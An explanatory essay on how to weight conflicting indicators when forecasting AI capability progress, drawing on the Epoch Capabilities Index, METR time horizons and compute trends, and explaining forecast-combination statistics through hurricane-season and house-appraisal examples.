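# Weighting conflicting indicators of unequal reliability when forecasting AI capability progress

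## Compute, algorithms and three kinds of disagreement

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Informed opinion varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it is plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off for lack of data or energy, and equally plausible that it will continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

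Forecasters try to narrow that range with indicators, which are measured quantities used to forecast other quantities, called targets. For example, the number of building permits a city grants this spring could be an indicator, with the number of homes finished there next year as its target. AI indicators often conflict, and some are much more reliable than others. Seasonal hurricane forecasters have faced the same problem for decades and learn within months how accurate they were, so their practice is a useful comparison.

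### What forecasters predict, and from what

One common target is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI systems, into a single score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

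score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so a computer can search for the values that best fit all the scores at once, and an easy old test and a hard new one end up on one scale. The units are arbitrary. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, gets 150. A gain of 20 points is therefore a step as large as the one between those two models.

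The other common target is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using a success rate of 50%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, evaluators time people on a set of tasks, run the model about eight times on each one, and fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, it was around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026),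 the best models now complete tasks that take a human about a working week. The two targets are closely correlated. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the capability score accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

Forecasters predict these targets largely from two inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed capability, and its growth is called algorithmic progress. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency triples every year, so a model that took 10,000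 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates its growth in a typical recent year. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as many operations per dollar as the year before, and developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, which together roughly match the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs. Algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten. A year of progress is therefore roughly equivalent to having ten times the computing power with the previous year's methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which came out around four years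 earlier.

The multiplication assumes that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which is only roughly true. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the transformer, the design that underlies current systems, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

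### Bias, scatter and shared error

Reliability is how closely an indicator or forecast has tracked what it is meant to predict. It has two components. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning has a bias, an error that is the same on average each time. A bus that comes four minutes early one day and four minutes late the next has no bias, but it has scatter. In terms of past errors, bias is their average and scatter is their standard deviation around that average. The two combine as

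mean squared error = bias² + scatter².

If the scale's readings also vary by about one kilogram, its mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5, and its typical error is √5, or about 2.2 kilograms. An owner who knows the bias can subtract it, which reduces the typical error to about one kilogram. Subtraction can't remove the remaining scatter, but averaging several readings will reduce it.

Published track records usually mix the two. Zeng and Davis's *June Update for the 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) reports that their June forecasts of accumulated cyclone energy have missed by an average of 43.4 units since 2017, in a basin where the median season has 110. Accumulated cyclone energy measures a season's total storm activity from the squared wind speeds of its storms every six hours. Forecasters of advanced AI have few comparable records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*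 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. Arguments about bias therefore rest on other evidence. For example, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses companies' internal data to argue that extrapolated time horizons overstate what AI can do in real research work.

Error correlation is the degree to which two signals tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Suppose two colleagues each estimate that a drive will take forty minutes. Both relied on the same traffic app, which had missed a closed bridge, and both arrive late. The second estimate added almost nothing to the first, however careful the second colleague was. The ECI and the time horizon may have this problem. Both showed progress speeding up in 2024, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have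 no good y-axis* suggests that a measurement artefact common to both could explain it, since the choice of benchmarks depends a good deal on which models are available to test.

How much weight a signal should get depends on how it disagrees with other signals, as well as on its reliability. Suppose a forecaster hears that growth in training compute is about to slow while algorithms keep improving. The forecaster then has three questions to answer, each requiring a different calculation. The first is how much each development affects capability. The second is how fast algorithms are improving, since studies give different figures. The third is whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace once compute growth slowed, which some researchers doubt.

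### Two causes that push in opposite directions

In June 2026, seasonal hurricane forecasters at Colorado State University had to weigh El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that suppresses Atlantic storms, against forecasts of a warm Atlantic, which feeds them. In *Extended Range Forecast of Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Activity and Landfall Strike Probability* (Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues, 2026), one climate model puts the Pacific 2.8 standard deviations above normal and the North Atlantic 2.0 above. Both oceans can be warm at once, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose which number to believe. The right weight for each cause is its effect size, which is how far it shifts the season's activity when the other stays fixed.

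Averaging the effects gives the wrong answer here. Zeng and Davis expect the strong El Niño to cut activity by about 30%. If the warm Atlantic alone would raise it by 20%, a figure chosen for illustration, and the effects multiply, the season comes out at 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of normal, a drop of 16%. The average of +20% and −30% is a drop of 5%, roughly what would happen if each cause were present at half strength. Adding a third factor with no effect leaves the season unchanged but shrinks the average drop to about 3%. If both causes instead cut activity by 30%, together they would remove about half of it, but the average would still be 30%, the same as for one cause alone.

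Ho and colleagues estimate how much training compute and better algorithms each add to AI capability, using their paper's original scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Capability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the growth in training compute, so a fourfold increase adds about 0.23. Better algorithms add about 0.30 a year with compute held fixed. Together they add 0.53 a year, close to the 0.55 observed among leading models. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, its contribution would drop to 0.12 and the total to about 0.41, so capability would still rise, but a little over a fifth more slowly. The two contributions should be added, since averaging 0.12 and 0.30 gives 0.21, half the right figure. The result depends on the accuracy of the coefficients (0.168 is the mean of values between 0.12 and 0.20 from three model families) and assumes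 that slower compute growth doesn't affect algorithmic progress.

Compute is usually better measured than algorithmic progress because it is far easier to count, but that is no reason to give it more weight in a forecast. How well someone can measure a cause has no bearing on how strongly it acts. For example, the US weather agency NOAA gave El Niño a 98% chance of being present at the season's peak, but that near-certainty did not make El Niño any stronger. Likewise, poor studies of algorithmic progress do not make its contribution any smaller. The forecast should reflect the uncertainty about that contribution with a wider range.

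### Two estimates of one quantity

Klotzbach and colleagues at Colorado State took their Atlantic temperatures from four climate models, which predicted +2.0, +3.5, +2.6 and −0.3 standard deviations for the same stretch of ocean in August and September. The ocean would have only one temperature, so at least three of these predictions had to be wrong. An average makes sense here because errors on either side of the truth partly cancel, and the plain average is about +2.0. The weights divide trust among estimates of a single number, so unlike effect sizes, they must add to one. Each weight should reflect the source's past accuracy and anything known about its present errors. The team leaned towards a cooler ocean than three of the models predicted because the tropical Atlantic had recently been cooling.

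Studies of algorithmic progress disagree in the same way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold fall each year. The 2025 benchmark-stitching paper gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The earlier estimate has the narrower interval, so it should get more weight, and a combined figure should be closer to threefold than sixfold.

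Before combining the two estimates, a forecaster has to check that they measure the same quantity. The 2024 study covered 2012 to 2023, measured how well models predict text, and left out improvements that developers make after the initial training. The 2025 study used scores on a broad set of benchmarks. Some of the gap may exist because the studies measured different quantities under the same name, and no weighting would remove that part. The two papers also share a lead author and a general approach, so their errors may well be correlated.

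### Two forecasts built on different models

In April 2026, the University of Arizona's *Forecast of the 2026 Hurricane Activities over the North Atlantic* put the coming season's accumulated cyclone energy (ACE) at 155. Colorado State's forecast that month was 90. The Arizona team used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, with predicted ocean temperatures as input. They knew that a very strong El Niño was possible and called their forecast of an active year surprising. The midpoint of the two forecasts is 122.5, almost exactly the long-term average of 123, so an insurer who used it would have prepared for an ordinary season, which neither team expected.

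Neither figure here was a reading of something that already existed. Each followed from a whole account of how oceans and storms are related, and the natural weight for an account is the probability that it is right. If a forecaster gives the first model probability p, the chance of any outcome is

p × (its chance under the first model) + (1 − p) × (its chance under the second).

This is a mixture, or linear pool. It averages the whole distributions, so it still shows that the season could be very active or quiet, which a single averaged number would hide. The average may still be the best guess for someone who can use only one number.

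Part of such a gap can come from disagreement about inputs. By June the Arizona forecast had fallen to 106, mainly because the tropical Atlantic had warmed less than expected, and Colorado State's had fallen to 70. The gap between the two forecasts shrank from 65 units to 36, and the remaining difference had more to do with the teams' methods and judgement.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) produces the same kind of split for AI. In its model, algorithmic progress depends on compute because researchers need compute for experiments, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its own spending, the model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, whereas extending the past trend gives 2029. Two people could agree on every past measurement of compute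 and capability and still disagree about the date. Sarma and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement as common, and say that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Someone who gave the compute-driven model a 60% chance of being right would get an average date in 2031, which neither model supports.

New evidence can then count for or against a model as a whole. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress is limited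 by compute and not by labour of any kind, so the finding should lower the probability assigned to their model. It is hard to judge by how much, because METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and because Anthropic, before the study came out, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

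## How error size and correlation set the weights

When two estimates of one quantity disagree, the best weights depend on how large each estimate's errors usually are and how strongly those errors are correlated. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of averaging estimates to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. Bates and Granger worked out how to give the better source more weight in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They used past errors to weight two sets of airline passenger forecasts and showed that the combination could be more accurate than either set alone.

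### The formula for two estimates

Suppose two appraisers value the same house. Neither is too high or too low on average, but the standard deviation of their errors is $10,000 for the better appraiser and $20,000 for the weaker one. In units of $10,000, s1 = 1 and s2 = 2. A buyer combines the two valuations, giving the better one a weight of w and the weaker one a weight of 1 − w. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that forecasters make weights add to one in the hope of keeping the combination unbiased when the separate forecasts are unbiased. If both appraisers said $300,000 and the weights added to 1.1, the combined estimate would be $330,000.

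The variance of the combined error is

w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2,

where r is the correlation between the two errors. Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero. Solving for that point gives

w1 = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2),

and the weaker valuation gets w2 = 1 − w1.

If the errors are unrelated, r is zero and the weights are 4/5 and 1/5. These are precision weights, each proportional to one divided by the variance of that source's error. The better appraiser's errors are half as large, so they have a quarter of the variance and the better valuation gets four times the weight. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the same rule holds for any number of estimates with uncorrelated errors. They also prove that the best combination is never less accurate than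 the best single estimate if the forecaster knows the variances and correlations exactly.

If the better appraiser says $300,000 and the weaker one says $330,000, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Weight on better valuation | Weight on weaker valuation | Combined valuation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | $306,000 | $8,900 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | $300,000 | $10,000 |
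| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | $290,000 | $8,900 |

A plain average of the two valuations has a typical error of about $11,200 when the errors are unrelated. The buyer would do better to use only the more reliable appraiser's valuation than to average the two.

### Why a weight can be zero or negative

At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker valuation gets no weight. Suppose the weaker appraiser is a trainee who copies the better appraiser's figure and adds random mistakes. If those mistakes have a variance of 3, the trainee's total error has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4 and a correlation of exactly 0.5 with the better appraiser's error. A buyer who already has the original figure learns nothing from the trainee's. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show in *Too similar to combine?* that, in general, the weaker estimate drops out when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger.

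Above that point the weaker valuation's weight turns negative. Suppose both appraisers rely on the recent sale of the house next door, and the weaker one relies on it too much. At a correlation of 0.8, whenever the better valuation is $10,000 too high, the weaker one is on average $16,000 too high. If the weaker valuation is above the better one, the neighbour's buyer probably overpaid, which pushed both figures up, so the true value is probably below both. If the better valuation is $300,000 and the weaker one is $330,000, the best estimate is $290,000, which is below the better valuation by a third of the gap between the two.

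The typical error is as low at a correlation of 0.8 as with no correlation. If the errors are unrelated, the weaker valuation gives the buyer a separate estimate of the house's value, and if they are strongly correlated, it helps the buyer work out how far off the better valuation is.

That second use requires an accurate value for r, which forecasters rarely have. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined growth forecasts from four major models of the US economy, whose errors had correlations from 0.82 to 0.96. In one case they calculated the weights from only five past quarters. The weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%, although the four individual forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%. Most researchers therefore rule out negative weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that even the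 standard optimal weights tend to do worse in practice than simple combinations.

The formula can still show how much a correlation matters. The two studies of algorithmic progress in section one, by Ho and different colleagues, estimate yearly gains of 2.8-fold (2024) and sixfold (2025). On a logarithmic scale, the 2024 study's 95% interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.27. If the 2025 study's range of onefold to fiftyfold is also a 95% interval, its standard deviation is about 1.0. If the two studies' errors are uncorrelated, the 2024 study gets 93% of the weight and the combined estimate is about threefold a year. A correlation of just 0.27, which is plausible for two such closely related studies, would reduce the 2025 study's weight to zero but lower the estimate only to 2.8-fold.

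The stated intervals matter more. A study's interval usually covers the noise in its data but not every mistake in its assumptions. If the 2024 study's true error were twice as large as its interval implies, its weight would fall to 77% and the combined estimate would rise to about 3.4-fold.

### The base rate as one more signal

A base rate is what has usually happened in similar past cases. In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what they expect before seeing the new evidence, and then updates it. The base rate is a natural prior. When the prior and the signal's errors both follow a bell curve, the update is the same calculation as precision weighting, with the base rate as one of the estimates:

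forecast = base rate + k × (signal − base rate), where k = s0² / (s0² + s²).

Here s0 is the standard deviation of past outcomes around the base rate, and s is the standard deviation of the signal's error.

For example, the long-term average for Atlantic accumulated cyclone energy is 123. Suppose that individual seasons vary around it with a standard deviation of 60, and that an ocean indicator points to a quiet season of 63. If the indicator's error has a standard deviation of 120, k is 0.2 and the forecast falls by 12, to 111. If the error's standard deviation is only 30, k is 0.8 and the forecast falls by 48, to 75. The noisy indicator reduces the forecast's standard deviation only from 60 to 54, while the accurate one reduces it to 27.

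The signal in this formula has to be raw evidence. A team that publishes a seasonal forecast may already have pulled its figure towards the historical average, and a reader who pulls it again counts the average twice. A forecaster who combines several signals also has to allow for correlations between their errors. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a Bayesian model for this case and finds that the answer is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are.

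A good base rate is harder to find for AI than for hurricanes, because the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both cover only a few years. A forecaster could use the average pace over the whole record or the pace since the 2024 speed-up, which would give different base rates. A large s0 is a reasonable way to express that doubt. It increases k, so new evidence moves the forecast further.

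### Yes-or-no events

Some targets are events that either happen or don't. Averaging works poorly for these. If two independent pieces of evidence each raise the chance of an event from 10% to 25%, together they should raise it above 25%, but their average is still 25%. The usual method works with odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the update into addition:

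new log-odds = base-rate log-odds + log(likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the signal if the event is going to happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether growth in training compute will slow sharply next year, and thinks the base rate for such a slowdown is 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, and their natural logarithm is −2.20. Then AI companies cut their chip orders. If such cuts come before 60% of slowdowns but also occur in 20% of other years, the likelihood ratio is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10. Adding the two logarithms gives −1.10, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Another independent signal of the same strength would raise the probability from 25% to 50%. If that second signal pointed in the opposite direction instead, it would subtract 1.10 and return the probability from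 25% to 10%.

Reliability is already part of this calculation. A signal that appears equally often whether or not the event is coming has a likelihood ratio of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the signal doesn't change the forecast.

Correlated signals need more care. Suppose the companies also sign fewer contracts for electricity. The same budget decision probably caused both cuts, so the contracts add little evidence once the forecaster knows about the chip orders. The forecaster should calculate the contracts' likelihood ratio using only years in which chip orders also fell. If contracts fell in 90% of those years when a slowdown followed and in 75% when none did, the ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability of a slowdown from 25% to 29%. A forecaster who treated the contracts as independent evidence with a ratio of 3 would have raised it to 50%.

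### Why extra sources soon stop helping

Several sources that agree can look like strong evidence even when they share most of their errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, state the result for J equally accurate sources, where every pair has the same correlation r:

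equivalent number of independent sources = J / (1 + (J − 1)·r).

| Correlation | 2 sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because sources share part of their error, and averaging cancels only the parts they don't share. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of sources is worth no more than two independent ones. The four economic models in Clemen and Winkler's other study were worth between 1.03 and 1.16 independent models, so any one of them contained most of the information in all four.

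This formula requires the correlation between forecasters' errors, but published figures sometimes give the correlation between the forecasts themselves. Two thermometers in the same garden will both read higher in July than in January, even if their errors are unrelated. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages it would sell each year. All worked from the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. Using that correlation in the formula makes the thirteen people equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. The true number could be higher, because their estimates would also have been correlated if all thirteen had been good at the task.

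A less accurate source can therefore be a better addition than a more accurate one. If a forecaster's existing estimate has an error variance of 1, adding an equally accurate estimate with a correlation of 0.8 lowers the variance to 0.9, while adding an uncorrelated estimate with twice the typical error lowers it to 0.8. Broomell and Budescu report a similar result from Hogarth, who found that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals available.

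Experts' errors are correlated partly because experts have similar training and use the same data. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that adding experts generally improved the accuracy of estimates much more than adding methods. In AI forecasting, an analysis by a separate team is therefore likely to be worth more than another calculation by the same team. The new team should also use different data if it can, because forecasts by different teams that all extrapolate METR's time horizons will share any fault in METR's tasks.

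### Biases that every source shares

Weighting can't remove a bias that all the sources share. If every estimate is on average 10 units too high, any weights that add to one, even if some are negative, give a combination that is also on average 10 units too high. If the biases differ, the combined bias is their weighted average, so errors cancel only when some sources are too high and others too low. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods.

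Close agreement between sources doesn't rule out a shared bias. Four thermometers on the same sunny wall may agree to within half a degree and all read five degrees too high. Someone who judged their reliability by their agreement would be confident in the wrong temperature. If Naam is right that extrapolated time horizons overstate what AI can do, and if the Epoch Capabilities Index also overstates it, a forecast that combines the two will be too high whatever their weights.

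Subtracting a shared bias requires past forecasts with known outcomes, and even then it may not help. Clemen and Winkler tried subtracting each economic model's average past error before combining the forecasts, and the results got slightly worse. The models had shown little bias, so the correction may mostly have added noise. AI forecasters have few past forecasts with known outcomes, so they often have to rely on a source with different weaknesses, such as records of how much useful work AI systems have done. If no such source exists, the forecaster should widen the range, and also shift it if there is good reason to think the bias runs in one direction.

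### Regression weights for opposing causes

These weights don't apply to causes that push in opposite directions, such as El Niño and a warm Atlantic. The usual tool for causes is regression, which finds the coefficients that best predict a target from several measured quantities. A cause's coefficient is the effect of one unit of that cause on the target, with the other causes in the regression held fixed, and a negative coefficient means that the cause reduces the target. Forecasters can also use regression to combine estimates, as Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984, but then each coefficient is the share of trust given to an estimate.

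Suppose a regression on past hurricane seasons gave

activity = 123 − 30 × Pacific warmth + 35 × Atlantic warmth,

with both oceans measured in standard deviations from normal. These coefficients are invented for illustration. If the Pacific is 2 above normal and the Atlantic is 1 above, the forecast is 123 − 60 + 35 = 98.

Holding the other cause fixed matters because causes often move together. Suppose the Atlantic has on average been 0.3 standard deviations warmer for each standard deviation of Pacific warmth. A forecaster who left the Atlantic out of the regression would get a Pacific coefficient of −30 + 0.3 × 35 = −19.5, because the warm Atlantic had offset part of El Niño's effect. In a year with a strong El Niño and a normal Atlantic, that forecaster would expect activity to fall by 39 units when it should fall by 60.

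The choice of which other variables to include in a regression can change the sign of an estimated effect. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes a study of whether capital punishment deters murder. As the researchers varied their assumptions about what drives homicide, their estimates ranged from 63.6 lives lost per execution to 20.9 lives saved. A narrow interval from any one of those regressions would have left out most of the uncertainty.

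Training compute and algorithmic efficiency present the same difficulty. Both have grown every year, so a regression of capability on the two would struggle to separate their effects. Ho and colleagues instead estimated the coefficient for compute from three families of models. Models in the same family usually share most of their methods and differ mainly in size and training compute, so comparing them comes closer to holding algorithms fixed. With compute growing fourfold a year, the estimates from the three families imply that it adds between 0.17 and 0.28 points a year to capability on the paper's scale.

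## Why a plain average often beats estimated weights

The formula for the best weights requires the true sizes of the sources' errors and the correlations between them. Forecasters don't know these, so they estimate them from past errors. The resulting weights often forecast no better than a plain average, and sometimes they do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because a plain average is just the case where all the weights are equal, so in theory the best weights should never do worse than it.

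### Forecasting growth in seven countries

Stock and Watson (2004) named the puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast economic growth in the G7 countries using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country, such as asset prices, wages and the money stock. They made a separate forecast from each predictor by regressing growth on that predictor and on past growth.

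*An approach to increasing forecast-combination accuracy through VAR error modeling* (Weigt and Wilfling, 2018) reuses the data and describes the design. The target was growth in either GDP or industrial production over the next two, four or eight quarters. That makes 42 cases for seven countries, or 39 without French GDP, whose series was too short. The individual forecasts began in 1973 and the combined ones in 1981, so even the earliest weights could draw on about eight years of errors.

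The individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than a benchmark that used only past growth. Combinations of them often beat that benchmark. Stock and Watson found that the most successful combinations, such as the plain average, reacted least to how well each forecast had done recently. According to Weigt and Wilfling, however, some combinations with weights that changed over time did best.

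Later studies also found that equal weights are often hard to beat. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) combined professional forecasts for the euro area and found that only a few of their methods beat equal weights for GDP growth and unemployment. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series in all. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers that compare simple forecasting methods with complex ones. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity increased forecast error by 27% on average, though that average covers many kinds of complexity besides estimated weights.

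### What it costs to estimate the weights

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. An appraiser who has been lucky with the last ten houses looks more accurate than she is, so her estimate for the eleventh gets too much weight.

The cost is easy to calculate if the sources' errors are unbiased, follow a bell curve and are independent from one occasion to the next. Choosing weights for K sources is then a regression with K − 1 free coefficients, because the weights must add to one. With n past forecasts,

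expected mean squared error = lowest possible mean squared error × (n − 1) / (n − K).

For two sources, estimating the weights from 10 past forecasts makes the mean squared error 12.5% higher than it would be with the true best weights. Estimating them from 100 makes it 1% higher.

Suppose the house buyer again has two appraisers whose errors are uncorrelated, and the better one's typical error is $10,000. The typical error of the combined valuation is then:

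| Weaker appraiser's typical error | Plain average | Weights from 10 past valuations | Weights from 100 past valuations | True best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $7,100 | $7,500 | $7,100 | $7,100 |
| $12,500 | $8,000 | $8,300 | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| $15,000 | $9,000 | $8,800 | $8,400 | $8,300 |
| $20,000 | $11,200 | $9,500 | $9,000 | $8,900 |

With 10 past valuations, the estimated weights beat the plain average only if the weaker appraiser's typical error is above about $14,100, which makes that appraiser's error variance more than twice the better one's. With 100 past valuations, the weaker appraiser's typical error only has to be above about $11,100.

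The error added by estimating weights rises quickly with the number of sources. Estimating weights for five appraisers from 10 past valuations raises the mean squared error by 80%, compared with 4% from 100 valuations.

Smith and Wallis also support a common recommendation to ignore the correlations and weight each source only by the size of its own past errors. Suppose two appraisers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. With 10 past valuations, the full formula still has an expected squared error 12.5% higher than a plain average, but weights based only on each appraiser's own errors raise it by less than 1%. These weights stay close to one half because both appraisers tend to do badly on the same houses, which makes their records similar.

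Claeskens and colleagues found that estimated weights can also be correlated with the forecasts they multiply, which can bias the combination even if every forecast in it is unbiased. They conclude that such a combination is not guaranteed to beat the plain average, or even the original forecasts.

### Why there is often little to gain

The best weights are often not much better than equal ones, so errors in estimating them can outweigh the gain. When the weaker appraiser's typical error is $12,500, the best weights are 61% and 39%, but they reduce the typical error of the combined estimate by only about $200 compared with a plain average. Near the bottom of the U-shaped error curve, a moderate change in the weight makes little difference. Wang and colleagues describe work by Elliott, who calculated the largest possible gain from the best weights and found that it was often too small to make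 up for the estimation error.

If every source is equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, equal weights are optimal. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) derives conditions under which equal weights are also optimal for combining whole probability distributions.

Sources are often about equally reliable because someone has already removed the bad ones. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that researchers usually select promising models before combining them, and that professional forecasters discard their weaker models before answering a survey. Publication bias may also make the plain average look better than it is, since researchers have little reason to draw attention to it when it does badly.

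### When the past is a poor guide

Weights fitted to past errors work well only if the errors keep roughly the same size and correlation. A structural break, a lasting change in how the target behaves, can make a source's record misleading. For example, an appraiser who did well while prices were steady may do badly in a boom. Qian and colleagues simulated such breaks and found that the plain average could beat more complicated methods by a wide margin.

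The forecaster could discard the data from before the break, but that leaves fewer errors to learn from. If only the last 10 of 100 valuations came after the boom began, using them alone raises the error added by estimating the weights from 1% back to 12.5%. The forecaster could also let the weights change gradually. According to Wang and colleagues, Diebold and Pauly showed with numerical examples that such weights can improve forecasts considerably when the sources are unstable, but other work found that they do quite poorly when nothing has changed.

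### Why tests seldom find a difference

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that much of the puzzle comes from the statistical tests researchers use. They simulated data for which the best weights on two models were 25% and 75%, fitted the models and weights on half of each sample, and compared the result with equal weights on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the standard test detected the advantage of the better weights less than half the time, because noise in the models' forecasts easily hides the effect of the weights.

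Few forecasters have anything like 1,000 outcomes. With only 40, a study can fail to find a significant gain from unequal weights even if there is one. Frazier and colleagues found that the problem disappears if the forecaster fits the models and the weights in a single step, and they demonstrated this with daily returns on American shares. This requires access to the models, so someone who has only published forecasts can't do it.

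### Climate models

Climate scientists face the same choice when they combine models. In *Risks of Model Weighting in Multimodel Climate Projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) tested weighting schemes in an idealised statistical model of climate projections. Equal weighting beat single models on average, and the best weights would have done better still. However, weights that misjudged the models' skill generally did worse than equal ones. When natural variability was large, the wrong weights could lose more accuracy, relative to equal weights, than the best weights could gain.

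DelSole, Yang and Tippett (2013), in *Is Unequal Weighting Significantly Better than Equal Weighting for Multi-Model Forecasting?*, compared equal and unequal weights on seasonal hindcasts of temperature and rainfall from several climate models. Hindcasts are forecasts made after the event using only data available before it. Over most of the globe, unequal weights were not significantly better than equal ones. Each season gives only one outcome a year, so even several decades of hindcasts are a small sample. Given what Frazier and colleagues found, the result is a reason not to trust estimated weights, but it doesn't prove that the models are equally good.

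### Unit weights for predictors

Simple weights can also work well in place of regression coefficients. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) examined models that put every predictor on the same scale, give it a weight of +1 or −1 according to the direction of its effect, and add up the results.

One comparison used 10 predictors, such as test scores and college grades, for 90 graduate students. The unit-weighted sum had a correlation of 0.60 with the students' later grades, compared with 0.57 for regression weights tested on students not used to fit them. In another comparison, which used 11 personality scores to separate two groups of psychiatric patients, the regression weights did better, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for unit weights. That sample had about 860 patients, so the regression had far more data for estimating its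 weights.

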